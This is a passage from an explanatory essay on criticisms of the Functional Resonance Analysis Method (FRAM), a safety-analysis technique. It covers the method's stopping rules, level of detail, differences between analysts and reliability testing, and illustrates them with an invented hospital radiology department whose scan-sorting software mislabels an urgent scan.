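# Criticisms of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method: stopping rules, subjectivity, validity and scale, and how they bear on AI components

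## How a FRAM analysis is made

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to model how people, machines and organisations carry out an activity together, and to find how ordinary variation in their work can combine to produce an accident or an unexpectedly good result. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, began developing it around 2000, first described it in 2004 and set it out at length in a 2012 book. FRAM originally stood for "Functional Resonance Accident Model". According to *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), the name changed because users at early meetings concluded that FRAM was a method rather than a model and had uses well beyond accidents. Analysts now apply it to past events and to procedures or designs still under discussion, most often in aviation and healthcare. Critics complain that FRAM gives the analyst no firm point at which to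 stop, that the resulting model depends on who draws it and is hard to check against reality, and that large models become unmanageable. A newer question is whether these complaints matter more or less when one of the components is an opaque, frequently updated AI system.

### Four principles and no starting model

Hollnagel (2018), in *A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM*, bases the method on four principles. The first, the equivalence of successes and failures, is that things go well and go wrong in much the same way, so an analyst should understand how the work normally succeeds before asking why it failed. The second, approximate adjustment, is that instructions never cover every condition people meet, so people adjust what they do, but only roughly, because time and information are short. The third, emergence, is that variation in a single activity is rarely large enough to explain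 an outcome, while variation in several can combine to produce a disproportionate effect. The fourth, functional resonance, is Hollnagel's name for that combination. He borrows the term from physics, where small pushes at the right frequency can set a large structure swinging, but he uses it only as an analogy, and the basic method does not calculate frequencies.

Hollnagel calls FRAM a "method-sine-model", a method without a model, and contrasts it with the usual "model-cum-method". An analyst who draws a fault tree, for instance, assumes from the start that an accident comes from some combination of component failures, and then looks for that combination. *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) describes most methods of work analysis as mapping the work onto an existing model, and FRAM as a way to produce one. Analysts using FRAM fix no hierarchy,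 sequence or set of causes in advance, and take the relations between activities from experience of the work.

The phrase is slightly overstated, because every activity still has to fit a form with six fixed slots, and the four principles already amount to a theory of how outcomes arise. Hollnagel partly concedes the first point, allowing that additional slots, or a completely different set, might be possible. But the contrast does hold for the content of a model. FRAM has no list of causes or failure types to work through, so the analyst has to decide what to include.

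### Step one: identify the functions

A FRAM model consists of functions, which are activities that produce a result. The analyst names each function with a verb phrase ("diagnose a patient", not "diagnosis") and draws it as a hexagon. Before listing any functions, the analyst settles the purpose and scope of the study, which Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026) count as step 0 in *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*. Hollnagel then recommends starting with a few main functions, perhaps four to six, and adding details later.

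Analysts get their material mainly from the people who do the job. Among the 68 healthcare studies that Luijcks and colleagues reviewed, 81% used interviews, half used documents and 43% used observation. Analysts usually aim to model work-as-done (how people carry out the work) rather than work-as-imagined (how procedures or managers describe it). Some studies model both to compare them. For example, *Evaluation of cardiovascular fall risk assessment and management in Dutch fall clinics* (2026) compares national guidelines with daily practice.

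An invented example shows how the parts fit together. In a hospital, software sorts incoming scans by urgency and a radiologist reads them. Five functions describe the activity: "take the scan" (a radiographer), "sort the scans by urgency" (the software), "read the scan" (the radiologist), "treat the patient" (a ward doctor, who also requests the scan) and "run the reading room" (the department). Each function can connect to others in six ways, which FRAM users call aspects. For "read the scan" they look like this:

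| Aspect | Meaning | In "read the scan" | Other end of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The images | Output of "take the scan" |
| Output | The result | The written report | Input of "treat the patient" |
| Precondition | A state that must hold before the start but does not trigger it | The patient's confirmed identity | Output of "take the scan" |
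| Resource | What the function needs or consumes while it runs | A radiologist on duty | Output of "run the reading room" |
| Control | What supervises or regulates the function | The reading protocol | Output of "run the reading room" |
| Time | Limits on timing, order or duration | The urgency label, which sets the scan's place in the queue | Output of "sort the scans by urgency" |

A coupling is a link in which one function's output serves as another function's input, precondition, resource, control or time. Analysts create a coupling by giving the output and the receiving aspect the same name, and the FRAM Model Visualiser, the free program most of them use, draws the line automatically. Hollnagel (2013) insists in *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment*, an earlier report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, that the written description of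 the functions is the model and that the diagram only illustrates it.

This is the first step that depends on the individual analyst's choices. The urgency label is listed above under Time, but another analyst could list it under Control, because it regulates what the radiologist does next. Hollnagel notes that Time could be treated as a kind of control, resource or precondition, and he lets the analysis team decide which aspects are worth describing. Critics who say that a model depends on who made it are questioning the method's reliability, which is how far different analysts, or one analyst on two occasions, reach the same result. How much this should trouble a user depends partly on the aim of the analysis. *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* (Sujan, Pickup and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "computational" FRAM, which describes a system objectively, from "reflexive" FRAM, which interprets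 participants' accounts of it.

Step one also makes models grow. Every aspect of a function under study must be the output of some other function, and every output must lead somewhere. The Visualiser marks loose ends with a red ring. In Hollnagel's teaching example, preparing instant noodles, his first draft had no source for the instruction to wait two to three minutes, so he added a function, "read the instructions", to supply it. If analysts applied this rule without limit, any model would keep growing forever.

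The division into foreground and background functions stops the expansion. The analyst examines the variability of foreground functions. Background functions are assumed to be stable and are not analysed further, so they mark the edge of the model. In the hospital, "run the reading room" is the only background function. It supplies a radiologist and a protocol, and the analyst does not ask where those come from. The protocol can be poor and still count as stable, so long as it stays the same while the radiologist works. But if sick leave often leaves the room short of staff, the function belongs in the foreground. It then needs an input of its own and perhaps a budget and a rota, each supplied by another function.

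*A FRAM Glossary* (2016), on the method's official website, gives a "semi-explicit stop rule" under which the analysis continues until no unexplained variability remains, meaning that it has reached functions the analyst can assume to be stable. The dispute over stopping starts with that assumption, because the analyst has to make it about the functions that the model leaves unexamined. The problem of scale starts there too, because moving a function into the foreground requires adding others.

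### Step two: describe the variability

Next, the analyst records how each function's output may vary from one occasion to the next. The analyst ignores differences in how a function is carried out if they don't change the output, as when a radiologist reads scans differently each day but produces the same reports.

The simple description rates an output on two scales, timing and precision. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all. It can also be precise, acceptable or imprecise, depending on what the function that receives it needs. A precise output meets that need, and an acceptable one requires some adjustment by the receiver. An imprecise one is incomplete, wrong, ambiguous or misleading, so the receiver has to take time to check and interpret it. The same urgency label could be precise for ordering a queue but imprecise for a ward doctor deciding whether to wait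 for the report. A more elaborate version in the glossary has ten dimensions, including duration, direction, force and sequence.

Hollnagel names three sources of variability: the function itself (a tired reader), its surroundings (pressure from colleagues, a noisy room) and the outputs of earlier, "upstream" functions. By default, he assumes that human functions vary often and widely, organisational functions vary slowly but widely, and technological functions are stable unless there is reason to believe otherwise. An analyst who followed these defaults would enter the sorting software as stable and leave wrong urgency labels out of the analysis. But Hollnagel also writes that technology can vary because its inner workings are often so complicated that nobody really knows how it functions, and he regards this as clearly true of software.

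In the 2013 report, Hollnagel used a more mechanical way of reaching a rating. He listed eleven working conditions, such as training, available time and quality of communication, and rated each as adequate, inadequate or unpredictable. For the function "planning" during a reorganisation at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden, he rated four conditions as inadequate: resources, training, communication and time. Two of these, training and time, carried a likely variability of "high", so he concluded that the variability of planning might be high. He called the ratings open to discussion and offered them mainly as an illustration. The 2018 handbook has no such table and relies on the team's knowledge of the work instead.

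So the analyst has to use judgement a second time, and in practice analysts do not seem to agree even on what "variability", the central term, means. Thirty-nine of the healthcare studies reviewed by Luijcks and colleagues mentioned variability in outputs or couplings. Thirteen used the term for variation in one function that affects others, ten for variation within a function with no mention of effects, and four for differences in what the people involved did. The other twelve used eight further interpretations.

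### Step three: aggregate the variability

The model built so far contains all potential couplings. To see how variability combines, the analyst needs an instantiation, which contains only the couplings active in one particular situation. For example, if the sorting software is down for maintenance one night, that night's instantiation leaves out the coupling between the urgency label and "read the scan", which remains in the model. The analyst can say which functions are upstream (earlier) or downstream (later) only in an instantiation, because the model doesn't specify the order of events.

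One afternoon in the invented hospital, a patient has a scan after hitting his head in a fall. The scanner is running behind, and his images arrive at half past four instead of three o'clock, so the output of "take the scan" is too late. The software marks the scan as routine although it shows a small bleed, so the output of "sort the scans by urgency" is imprecise. The radiologist, whose shift ends at five, has forty scans waiting and works down the list in the order given. The night reader opens only scans marked urgent, so nobody sees the bleed until morning.

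None of the three variations would have done this alone. With the right label, the late scan would have gone to the top of the queue. On a quiet afternoon, the wrong label would have delayed the reading by only a few minutes, because the radiologist would soon have reached the end of the list. Even a busy radiologist would have read a prompt, correctly labelled scan first. The late scan, the software's mistake and the radiologist's way of coping with a long list were all ordinary variations, and FRAM users call their combined effect functional resonance. One variation can also offset another. If a radiographer had noticed that the patient was drowsy and telephoned the reading room, the wrong label would have had less effect.

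How a function responds to a missing or late aspect is less settled than the diagrams suggest. ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, compares a function to a line of computer code that runs if all its aspects are present and as expected, and otherwise waits. However, Hollnagel's 2013 report had already allowed for people carrying out a function even though its preconditions are not met. For example, a radiologist in a hurry might well read a scan before anyone has confirmed whose it is.

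To find likely trouble spots, Hollnagel suggests looking for functions with many couplings. "Read the scan" stands out, with five couplings leading into it. When he wrote the handbook, analysts traced couplings by hand, and mostly qualitatively, because there was no accepted way to express variability in numbers. ICAO describes newer versions of the software that can assign numbers to functions and sample their variation at random. Manual tracing becomes harder as a model grows, because each added function brings more couplings to follow and more combinations to consider.

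Validity, which comes in several kinds, is the degree to which a model is right about the system for the purpose it serves, and it also becomes a pressing question at this step. A list of functions can already be wrong about the work. An analyst who then names three variations that could together delay a diagnosis is also making a claim about what will happen in the hospital, and that claim could be false even if every function on the list is correct. Only 30 of the 68 studies in the healthcare review reported any part of step three, so more than half described no combination of variability that anyone could test.

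### Step four: manage the variability

In the last step, the analyst recommends ways to damp variability that leads to bad results and to strengthen variability that leads to good ones. In the invented hospital, damping might mean having the radiologist glance at every unread "routine" head scan before going home. Strengthening might mean giving radiographers a direct line to the reading room, so that the telephone call no longer depends on one attentive person.

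FRAM users have little guidance on the fourth step. Hollnagel's handbook concentrates on the first two steps, treats the third in part and sets the fourth aside as going beyond the basics. Sujan and colleagues find the fourth step "significantly underspecified" even in the 2012 book, which they think offers little more than advice to monitor and control variability. They fear that users will fall back on containing variation, a habit of older safety thinking, and neglect the ability of staff to succeed when conditions change. Their own study of deteriorating surgical patients produced suggestions that included more opportunities for staff to talk informally and learn across departments. They concede that such suggestions may be too generic for a hospital to put into practice directly from the analysis.

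## Deciding where a model should stop

### Why a model keeps growing

A FRAM model tends to grow because each function added to supply an aspect has aspects of its own. For example, once staff shortages bring "run the reading room" into the foreground, it needs a rota, a budget and opening hours, and three new functions have to supply them. One of these, "draw up the rota", needs a list of employed radiologists, a record of approved leave and the rules on working time. "Recruit radiologists" would supply the list, but recruitment depends on trained doctors, a salary budget and permission to hire. To supply the trained doctors, the analyst would have to model medical schools.

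If each function needs three aspects and a different new function supplies each one, the first function requires 3 others, those 3 require 9, and those 9 require 27, which makes 40 in total. One more round would add 81. Real models grow more slowly because one function often supplies several aspects. "Read the scan" has five incoming couplings but only three suppliers, and "set the budget" could serve both the rota and recruitment. The example also contains a loop, since the ward doctor who receives the report also requested the scan. But overlaps and loops would stop the growth only if the activity depended on nothing outside itself, and a hospital department depends on many outside things.

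Hollnagel ran into the same regress in his 2013 study of the Ringhals nuclear plant. The function "planning" needed competent staff, so he added "training" to supply the competence. Training then needed competent instructors, which he called almost paradoxical, presumably because instructors also get their competence from training. He stopped there, with two functions.

A background function ends the regress because it needs only an output. If the analyst puts all three suppliers of the first function in the background, the count stops at 4 instead of growing to 40. In the instant-noodle example, the model grew from six functions in the first draft to nine and stopped there because five of the nine were background functions. One of them, "enjoy cup noodles", is at the end of the model. It receives the finished noodles, and the analyst doesn't have to describe how anyone eats them.

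Analysts can also keep a model small by leaving an aspect unnamed. In the 2018 handbook, Hollnagel remarks that waiting two to three minutes arguably requires a clock, then disregards the clock for the time being. He leaves such choices to the analysis team, though he warns that a model with only inputs and outputs is just a flow chart. An unnamed aspect is harder to challenge than a background function because it doesn't appear in the diagram, whereas the software shades background functions grey to show where the analyst stopped. But many diagrams have no background functions either. Luijcks and colleagues found them in only 65% of published healthcare diagrams.

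### How far out, how fine and how much data

The complaint that FRAM has no stopping rule covers three decisions, which Sujan and colleagues list separately when they ask analysts to reflect on their boundaries, resolution and data. An analyst could keep the hospital model's boundary where it is and still split "read the scan" into "open the images", "compare with earlier scans" and "dictate the report". Background functions don't limit this growth, because it happens inside the boundary. The analyst could also keep the same five functions and double the number of interviews.

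The decisions affect one another. "Compare with earlier scans" needs the earlier scans, so the finer model also needs a function that stores them. More interviews may reveal functions that nobody had thought of.

The official guidance treats the three decisions unevenly:

| Decision | Hollnagel, 2018 handbook | Hollnagel, 2013 report | ICAO, 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far out | Expansion stops at background functions. One that can vary and affect the foreground should itself become a foreground function. | Functions have no "natural" boundaries. The boundary must reflect the focus of the study, and the analyst can widen or narrow it later. | No stopping criterion, and no definition of foreground or background functions. |
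| How fine | There is no single correct level, and a model will typically mix levels. The analyst can break down a foreground function that may vary significantly. | Begin at a level that makes sense for the activity. In principle, this is the level at which a function's variability has an impact. | Keeping the scale and scope of the analysis consistent takes time. |
| How much data | Before the interviews, think through how much information the study needs and how it will help. | Repeat the work until there is a clear and common understanding of how the system functions. | Analysts need detailed information about the system before they start. |

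These sources disagree on whether a model should keep to one level of detail. Hollnagel expects a mixture, so an analyst following him could put "run the reading room", which covers a whole department's work, next to "dictate the report", which takes one person a few minutes. An analyst following ICAO would probably treat that as a fault, because ICAO counts a consistent scale among the things analysts have to spend time on. Sujan and colleagues also write of establishing a consistent scale, whether macro, meso or micro.

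In practice, the available data can determine the level of detail before anyone has considered variability. The Ringhals documents described the organisation in general terms, so Hollnagel kept his analysis general too. He acknowledged that, because he stopped so early, he could not work out the effects of variable planning until someone had described the functions that depended on it.

### The completeness check

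Hollnagel calls a model "syntactically complete" when the Visualiser no longer marks any loose aspect with a red ring. He also writes that the method ensures that the analyst will identify all the necessary functions, wherever the model starts. This claim is too strong, because the software can check only the aspects someone has entered.

A much smaller model of the hospital can pass the check. "Take the scan" has one output, the images. "Read the scan" takes the images as its input and produces a report, and "treat the patient" takes the report as its input. Every aspect has a partner, so no red ring appears, even though the model leaves out the sorting software, the protocol and the staffing. An analyst who added the rota, the budget and the recruitment of radiologists could also produce a model without red rings, so passing the check is no reason to prefer either boundary.

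The software also automatically shades grey any function with only outputs or only inputs, treating it as a background function. "Run the reading room" turns grey whether the analyst has studied a year of staffing records or ran out of time before filling in the other aspects. The shading shows where the description ends, and the analyst still has to find out whether the function is stable.

Hollnagel does give some advice about the boundary. He tells analysts to ask whether the output of any background function could vary, and whether they have left out parts of the activity that everyone takes for granted. He also suggests showing the model to people who know the work but aren't on the analysis team. All of this depends on what those people know, so the choice of informants matters.

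### When to stop interviewing

For data collection, at least, researchers have used a definite rule. Damen, de Vos and colleagues (2018), in *Preoperative anticoagulation management in everyday clinical practice*, studied how staff in two cardiothoracic surgery departments, one Australian and one Dutch, manage blood-thinning drugs before planned open-heart surgery. Patients may bleed if they keep taking the drug or have a stroke if they stop, so staff must decide whether to continue, interrupt or temporarily replace it.

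The researchers built a first model from clinical guidelines. They then interviewed 18 professionals, ten in Australia and eight in the Netherlands, and updated the models after each interview. They stopped once three consecutive interviews had produced no new function, which they called data saturation. The final models had 8 main functions in Australia and 10 in the Netherlands. The whole analysis took about 47 hours per site, which the researchers considered comparable to a conventional root cause analysis. The interviews and accompanying modelling took 20 of those hours.

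Three of the Australian nurses gave a joint interview, so there were eight interviews at each site, and every function must have come up by the fifth interview. This is reasonable evidence that the staff in these two groups described the same main activities, and that another colleague from the same group would probably have added little.

Researchers following the rule can more easily miss functions that few people mention. Suppose one informant in five would mention a function, and that informants answer independently. It would go unmentioned in three interviews in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and in all eight about one time in six. The real chance of missing it may be higher, because the informants were not independent. The researchers started with one contact at each hospital and recruited further people through those they interviewed. Damen and colleagues acknowledge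 that this may have selected a particular network of professionals, and people who work closely together may well overlook the same things.

The people interviewed may all be unaware of some functions. One function in both models is following the agreed drug plan at home, which patients do, but only staff were interviewed. The researchers found that this function had no formal input and seemed to depend on the patient's memory and on earlier instructions. A patient might have described help that further interviews with surgeons would be unlikely to reveal, such as a husband who keeps a calendar or a pharmacist who telephones.

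Saturation also does not settle which functions are coupled, because the researchers counted only new functions. The list of functions had stopped growing by the time they presented the finished Dutch model, but staff still disagreed about a link between two of them. Senior staff questioned whether anaesthetists could alert others to a missing or incorrect drug plan, and a junior registrar replied that he had occasionally seen it happen.

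Rare conditions pose a similar problem. People who describe their everyday work may never mention what they do when the records system fails or a key nurse is away. At both sites, individual employees had developed their own aids, such as a notebook or a checklist, and Damen and colleagues warn that these could become a risk when their user is absent. The researchers did not observe the work directly, and they accept that real practice may differ from their models. A few days of observation would have helped them model ordinary work, but probably not events that happen once a year.

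The saturation rule works only after the analyst has chosen a boundary and a level of detail. Damen and colleagues limited their study to the period before surgery, so an activity in the recovery ward would not have counted as new. The Dutch model also treats the checks on admission as one function. If the researchers had made each check a separate function, later interviews might have kept adding new functions.

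### The missing standard for granularity

FRAM users were already discussing this problem in 2009. *FRAM 2009 Impressions* (2009), a set of informal notes from a workshop in France, records a presentation by two analysts working on air traffic control, Joerg Leonhardt and Luigi Macchi. They said that an analyst has to choose a granularity fine enough to capture variability, and that natural boundaries "are not fixed all the time". Another participant, Rogier Woltjer, described systems in which zooming into a function uncovers more functions. On the last day, the group listed "granularity", "boundary" and "degree of detail" among the terms to define.

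Thirteen years later, Sujan and colleagues still found gaps in the guidance. In the five healthcare studies they examined, most analysts had pragmatically picked one level of detail and stayed there. In an exception, analysts modelled neurosurgery with 64 functions at the most detailed level, then grouped these into 20 broader functions and then into 7. All three versions describe the same work, and the basic method includes no guidance on which one to use.

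Hollnagel's principled reason for not setting a standard is that FRAM is "scale invariant", meaning that the same six aspects can describe a small action or the work of an entire organisation. A FRAM model has no levels, so analysts can use one set of categories throughout. This keeps the method simple, but a function looks the same in the model whether or not the analyst has chosen a useful level of detail.

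Newer software makes it easier to move between levels of detail. *Introducing Hierarchical Grouping in the FRAM Model Visualizer Sandbox* (2025) presents a grouping feature as a way to avoid choosing between a large, tangled diagram and a shallow one. The feature should help readers, but somebody has to describe the detailed functions before the software can collapse them into groups, so the analyst still has to decide how much detail is worth collecting.

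Hollnagel's 2013 report gives the most useful criterion, which is to describe functions at the level where their variability has an impact. Splitting "read the scan" into smaller functions makes sense if radiologists sometimes skip the comparison with earlier scans and their reports suffer, but makes little sense if they only open the images in a different order. The criterion is difficult to apply because the analyst needs to know something about the effects of variability before deciding where to look for it.

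### How far the purpose settles the boundary

The usual reply is that a study's purpose sets its boundary, so a universal standard would do more harm than good. A manager redesigning the rota and a doctor studying reading errors need different models of the same department. But a vague purpose settles less of the boundary than a specific one.

Suppose the question is whether the radiologists can clear their list by five o'clock on an ordinary weekday. The question specifies an outcome, a place and a period. The day's rota is already fixed, so "run the reading room" can stay in the background. The period matters most here, because over months or years people may also revise the reading protocol, and an analyst studying that longer period would have to model how they write and maintain it.

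Now suppose the purpose is to find out how a bleed could go unread overnight. Hollnagel counts a function as foreground if its variability may affect the outcome, but the study is partly meant to discover which functions those are. He recommends that analysts start with a guess and revise it, and he expects the set of functions to converge sooner or later. That works when something exposes a bad guess. But if everyone accepts that a background function is stable, nobody examines its variability, and the analysis is unlikely to prove them wrong.

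"Stable" can also mean two things. It may mean that an output does not change during the activity, which is a factual claim that staffing records could confirm. Or it may mean that the output changes too rarely or too slightly to matter. If the reading room lacked its evening radiologist three times last year, it was properly staffed on more than 99% of evenings. An analyst studying average waiting times could reasonably call that stable. In a study of missed bleeds, those three evenings may be the ones that matter, and calling the function stable means judging that the risk is small enough to ignore.

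FRAM's own principle of emergence makes that judgement hard to defend. The danger of a radiologist's absence depends on how many scans arrive late and how many are mislabelled that evening, so the analyst can't assess it from absences alone. If the analyst leaves a function in the background, it is excluded from the step that would combine these factors.

A constant arrangement can be dangerous too. If a fixed rule limits the night reader to urgent scans, that rule never varies during a shift. The function that produces it therefore qualifies as a background function, even though the rule helped to leave the bleed unread. The model can show the rule as a control on the night reader's work, but it does not extend to who made the rule or whether they had considered what happens when the software is wrong.

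Hollnagel's method lets an analyst reconsider where the model stops by moving a background function into the foreground at any time. The Visualiser also has a free-text description field, which Hollnagel recommends for points that the team discussed but left out. An analyst could use it to record what each background function keeps constant, for how long, and what evidence supports this. A reviewer who read "evening radiologist absent three times last year, treated as stable" could dispute the decision, and a later analyst could check whether it still held. Hollnagel's handbook does not require such a note, and a model without one can still pass the completeness check.

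## Why different analysts produce different models

Two analysts could agree on where the hospital model stops and still model what is inside that boundary differently. Suppose that Meera and Jonas, both careful and experienced, study the invented radiology department separately. They interview the same staff, read the same protocol and both want to find out how a scan showing a bleed could go unread overnight. Each has to decide what counts as a function, which aspect a link belongs to, how to rate variability and how to combine the ratings.

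### From the same interviews to two models

Analysts first choose which parts of the work to model as functions. Meera gives the sorting software its own function, "sort the scans by urgency", because radiologists act on the label it produces. Jonas treats the software as equipment, like the scanner, so in his model the ordered list of scans is an output of "run the reading room". Both choices fit FRAM's definition of a function. But because "run the reading room" is a background function, Jonas never asks whether the software could mislabel a bleed.

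Other analysts may often make Jonas's choice. Luijcks and colleagues classified the functions in 104 healthcare diagrams and found social functions in all of them, technological functions in 25 and organisational functions in 12. Hospitals are full of equipment, so presumably many analysts treated it as something people use rather than giving it a function of its own.

Analysts must also choose which aspect a link belongs to. McMillan (2026), in *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, modelled how staff at a British animal hospital give drugs by infusion. McMillan gives an accurate body weight as an example of a precondition for calculating a dose. But the weight could also be a resource, because the person doing the calculation uses it, or even an input, because the calculation turns it into a dose. McMillan found that telling a precondition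 from a resource could seem "somewhat semantic" and might not improve the model or the solutions. McMillan worked alone and had no formal FRAM training, so inexperience may explain some of the difficulty, but the definitions do overlap.

In the radiology department, the overlap affects how analysts classify the patient's earlier scans, which the radiologist compares with the new one. Meera lists them as a precondition of "read the scan" because the protocol tells staff to fetch them first. Jonas lists them as a resource because the radiologist consults them while reading. If the archive is slow one afternoon, Meera's model suggests the radiologist will wait and the report will be late. Jonas's model suggests the radiologist will start anyway, so the report will be on time but less precise. Meera would probably recommend a faster archive, and Jonas a warning on any report written without a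 comparison.

The distinction between aspects is only semantic if the analyst finds out what people do when the item is missing. Asking the radiologists one question would settle this for Meera and Jonas, whichever aspect they had chosen. The danger is that an analyst infers the answer from the label instead of asking.

Analysts can also leave out an aspect that their own findings call for. Luijcks and colleagues found that Time was the least used aspect, averaging 1.35 couplings per diagram for foreground functions, compared with 12.76 for Input. In several studies, analysts never used Time but still concluded that time played a large part in the work, for instance through time pressure or late replacement of instruments.

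The analysts then rate variability. Suppose Jonas has changed his mind and given the software its own function, and both analysts learn that 3% of the labels are wrong. Meera rates the output as imprecise because a wrong label can mislead the radiologist. Jonas rates it as acceptable because the radiologists told him that they usually notice wrong labels and adjust. Both ratings follow FRAM's rules, because its precision scale depends on what the receiving function needs and doesn't account for how often errors occur.

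Published studies differ in what they describe at this step, as well as in what they mean by "variability". Luijcks and colleagues found that, of the 31 healthcare studies that described variable outputs, 16 described effects on other functions and 7 described the different outputs a function could have. An analyst who records effects has already started on the next step, which is to work out how variations combine.

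Meera concludes that a late scan, a wrong label and a long list could together leave a bleed undetected until morning. Jonas accepts each of these variations but expects the ward doctor to notice that the patient is drowsy and phone the reading room. The basic method has no rule for deciding whether the call would offset the other variations.

Some analysts replace this judgement with a calculation. In a neurosurgery study that Sujan and colleagues describe, 15 staff rated the variability of each function in a survey. The researchers converted the answers into probabilities, ran a simulation and ranked the couplings by the probability that a function would resonate and by how many downstream connections it had. Two people who ran this simulation on the same model and answers should get much the same ranking. But the number of downstream connections depends on how the analyst divided the work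 into functions. If Meera split "read the scan" into three functions, she could change the ranking even though nothing in the hospital had changed.

### What published studies report

The review by Luijcks and colleagues is the best evidence of how analysts handle these choices in healthcare. They searched seven databases up to December 2025, screened 995 papers after removing duplicates, and included 68 peer-reviewed studies that contained a FRAM diagram. Two reviewers extracted the data independently.

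| What the study reported | Studies (of 68) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and functions (steps 0 and 1) | 68 | 100% |
| Variability (step 2) | 45 | 66% |
| Combined variability (step 3) | 30 | 44% |
| Consequences or recommendations (step 4) | 28 | 41% |
| All four steps | 20 | 29% |
| Independent analysis by at least two authors | 18 | 26% |
| Consensus among authors | 14 | 21% |
| An assessment of inter-coder reliability | 1 | 1% |

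The reviewers counted a step as reported if a study addressed at least one item on their list for that step, so even the 20 "complete" studies may have covered some steps thinly. Of the 30 studies credited with step three, 21 discussed how variability in different functions could combine, and 17 did so mainly by describing how a function influenced the outcome. Eight of the 28 studies that made recommendations had skipped step three, and most of those eight had also skipped step two, so their recommendations did not rest on a full analysis of variability.

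Analysts can have good reasons for leaving out steps. Luijcks and colleagues point out that an analyst who just wants to understand how work proceeds may need only the scope and the functions, and "understanding" was the most common aim, in 39 studies. They also suggest that analysts may leave out steps because they lack time, or because hospital staff without much training in this way of thinking about safety carry out many of the analyses.

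Failing to explain how functions were derived from the data is harder to excuse, since every study had to derive them. Fifty-eight studies described the process, but they used ten different techniques. The most common, in 12 studies, was "iterative analysis", which could mean almost anything. Only 13 studies supported their functions with quotations from their sources. Without such quotations, a reader of Jonas's study could not tell that staff had talked about the software at length and that he had decided to treat it as equipment.

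The diagrams also varied a good deal in size, averaging 22.7 functions with a standard deviation of 14.7. Diagrams with 8 and 37 functions would both be within about one standard deviation of the average. This spread mixes differences between analysts with differences in the work they studied, so it isn't clear evidence that analysts disagree. Heart surgery involves more activities than renewing a prescription, whoever draws the model. The number of background functions varied even more in proportion, with an average of 8.3 and a standard deviation of 10.3. Analysts' different standards for placing boundaries could explain this, but so could the subjects of the studies.

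Luijcks and colleagues did not rate the quality of the studies because no valid tool exists for doing so with a FRAM analysis. They treat good reporting as a proxy for quality, which is reasonable only up to a point. Meera and Jonas could both describe their interviews, list every function, rate every output and make recommendations, and the reviewers would credit both with all four steps. Their reports would show how each had worked, but not which was right about the software. A poorly reported study may also rest on excellent fieldwork. The review therefore supports the complaint that most published healthcare studies give readers too little information to judge whether another analyst would have reached the same result. It does not establish the broader claim that FRAM is unreliable.

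### The 84% agreement in the dental study

One figure in this literature looks like a measurement of reliability, and it comes from *A systems approach using the functional resonance analysis method* (2018). Ross, Sherriff and colleagues studied why Scottish dentists often fail to apply fluoride varnish, a coating that prevents decay, to young children's teeth. Guidelines recommend it twice a year, but only 18% of registered children aged two to five were getting it that often. The researchers combined official monitoring data, a survey of 1,090 dentists, 43 interviews and a workshop with 56 participants into a model with 33 functions.

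After drafting an initial model, two researchers took a sample of the source material, including interview extracts, survey results and workshop notes, and independently assigned each item to a function. They agreed on 84% of the items, then discussed the rest and revised the model where appropriate.

The 84% is a simple percentage, not corrected for chance. Researchers often make that correction with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). The size of the correction depends on how the extracts were distributed across functions. If the two researchers had spread them evenly over 33 functions, they would have agreed by chance about 3% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.83. If 70% of the extracts had belonged to a single function, such as applying the varnish, they would have agreed by chance about 49% of the time, and kappa would be about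 0.68. Either kappa would be respectable for this kind of sorting.

The larger limitation is that both researchers sorted the extracts into the same model. Suppose Meera and Jonas both used Jonas's first model, which has no function for the software, to sort the remark "the computer puts the list in order". They would probably both assign it to "run the reading room" and score perfect agreement, and Meera's alternative would never come up. The dental study's exercise showed that the initial functions were clear enough for two people to use in much the same way. It did not test whether two people starting from the raw material would have identified those functions, or cover couplings, ratings of variability or combined effects.

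A direct test would be to have separate teams model the same system and compare their models. No published study appears to have done this with FRAM. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, noted that no one had formally tested FRAM's reliability, although researchers have run such tests on other hazard analysis methods. So the disagreement between Meera and Jonas is plausible, but nobody knows how large such disagreements usually are.

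### Whether a repeat test would be fair

Grabbe and colleagues doubt that test-retest studies, the usual test of reliability, suit FRAM. In these studies, different people apply a method to the same case, or one person applies it twice. They expect repeated FRAM analyses to differ, because the method sets no standard for data or detail and its results depend heavily on the team's competence. They conclude that test-retest "seems inappropriate", particularly for large and complex models, and that analysts can increase a model's reliability but cannot prove it.

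The premises are convincing, but critics could use all of them. If analysts are likely to get different results from the same case, a test would show how much the results differ and at which step they diverge. A test is not the wrong one just because a method is expected to do badly on it. Grabbe and colleagues also cite, apparently with approval, the principle that a method can be valid only if it is reliable. On that principle, FRAM would be hard to defend as valid if nobody can demonstrate its reliability, yet they want to use it as a basis for assessing the risks of automated driving.

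Their objection does hold against a crude version of the test, in which the researcher counts matching hexagons. One analyst may write "read the scan" where another writes "open the images" and "dictate the report", and the two could still agree completely about the hospital. A fairer test would compare the analysts' conclusions, such as whether both found that a wrong label on a busy afternoon could leave a bleed unread, and whether they made similar recommendations. Researchers could also give several analysts the same interview transcripts, so that any differences would come from the analysts rather than from whom they had interviewed.

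Instead of a test, Grabbe and colleagues recommend mixed methods and several sources of data, such as documents, interviews, observation, simulations and workshops. This should reduce the influence of any one informant. A nurse may describe a telephone call that the protocol omits, and an observer may see a shortcut that nobody mentions in an interview. But most analysts already use several sources. Luijcks and colleagues found more than one type in 50 of the 68 studies. More sources also wouldn't resolve the disagreement between Meera and Jonas, who interpreted the same information differently. To reveal such differences, a study needs a second analyst who works independently long enough to form a separate interpretation.

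### When different accounts are legitimate

Sujan and colleagues offer a more careful defence, based on their distinction between computational and reflexive FRAM. They accept that different analysts should produce largely similar models in computational FRAM, and they think shared vocabularies and software checks could help achieve this. They give the neurosurgery simulation as an example.

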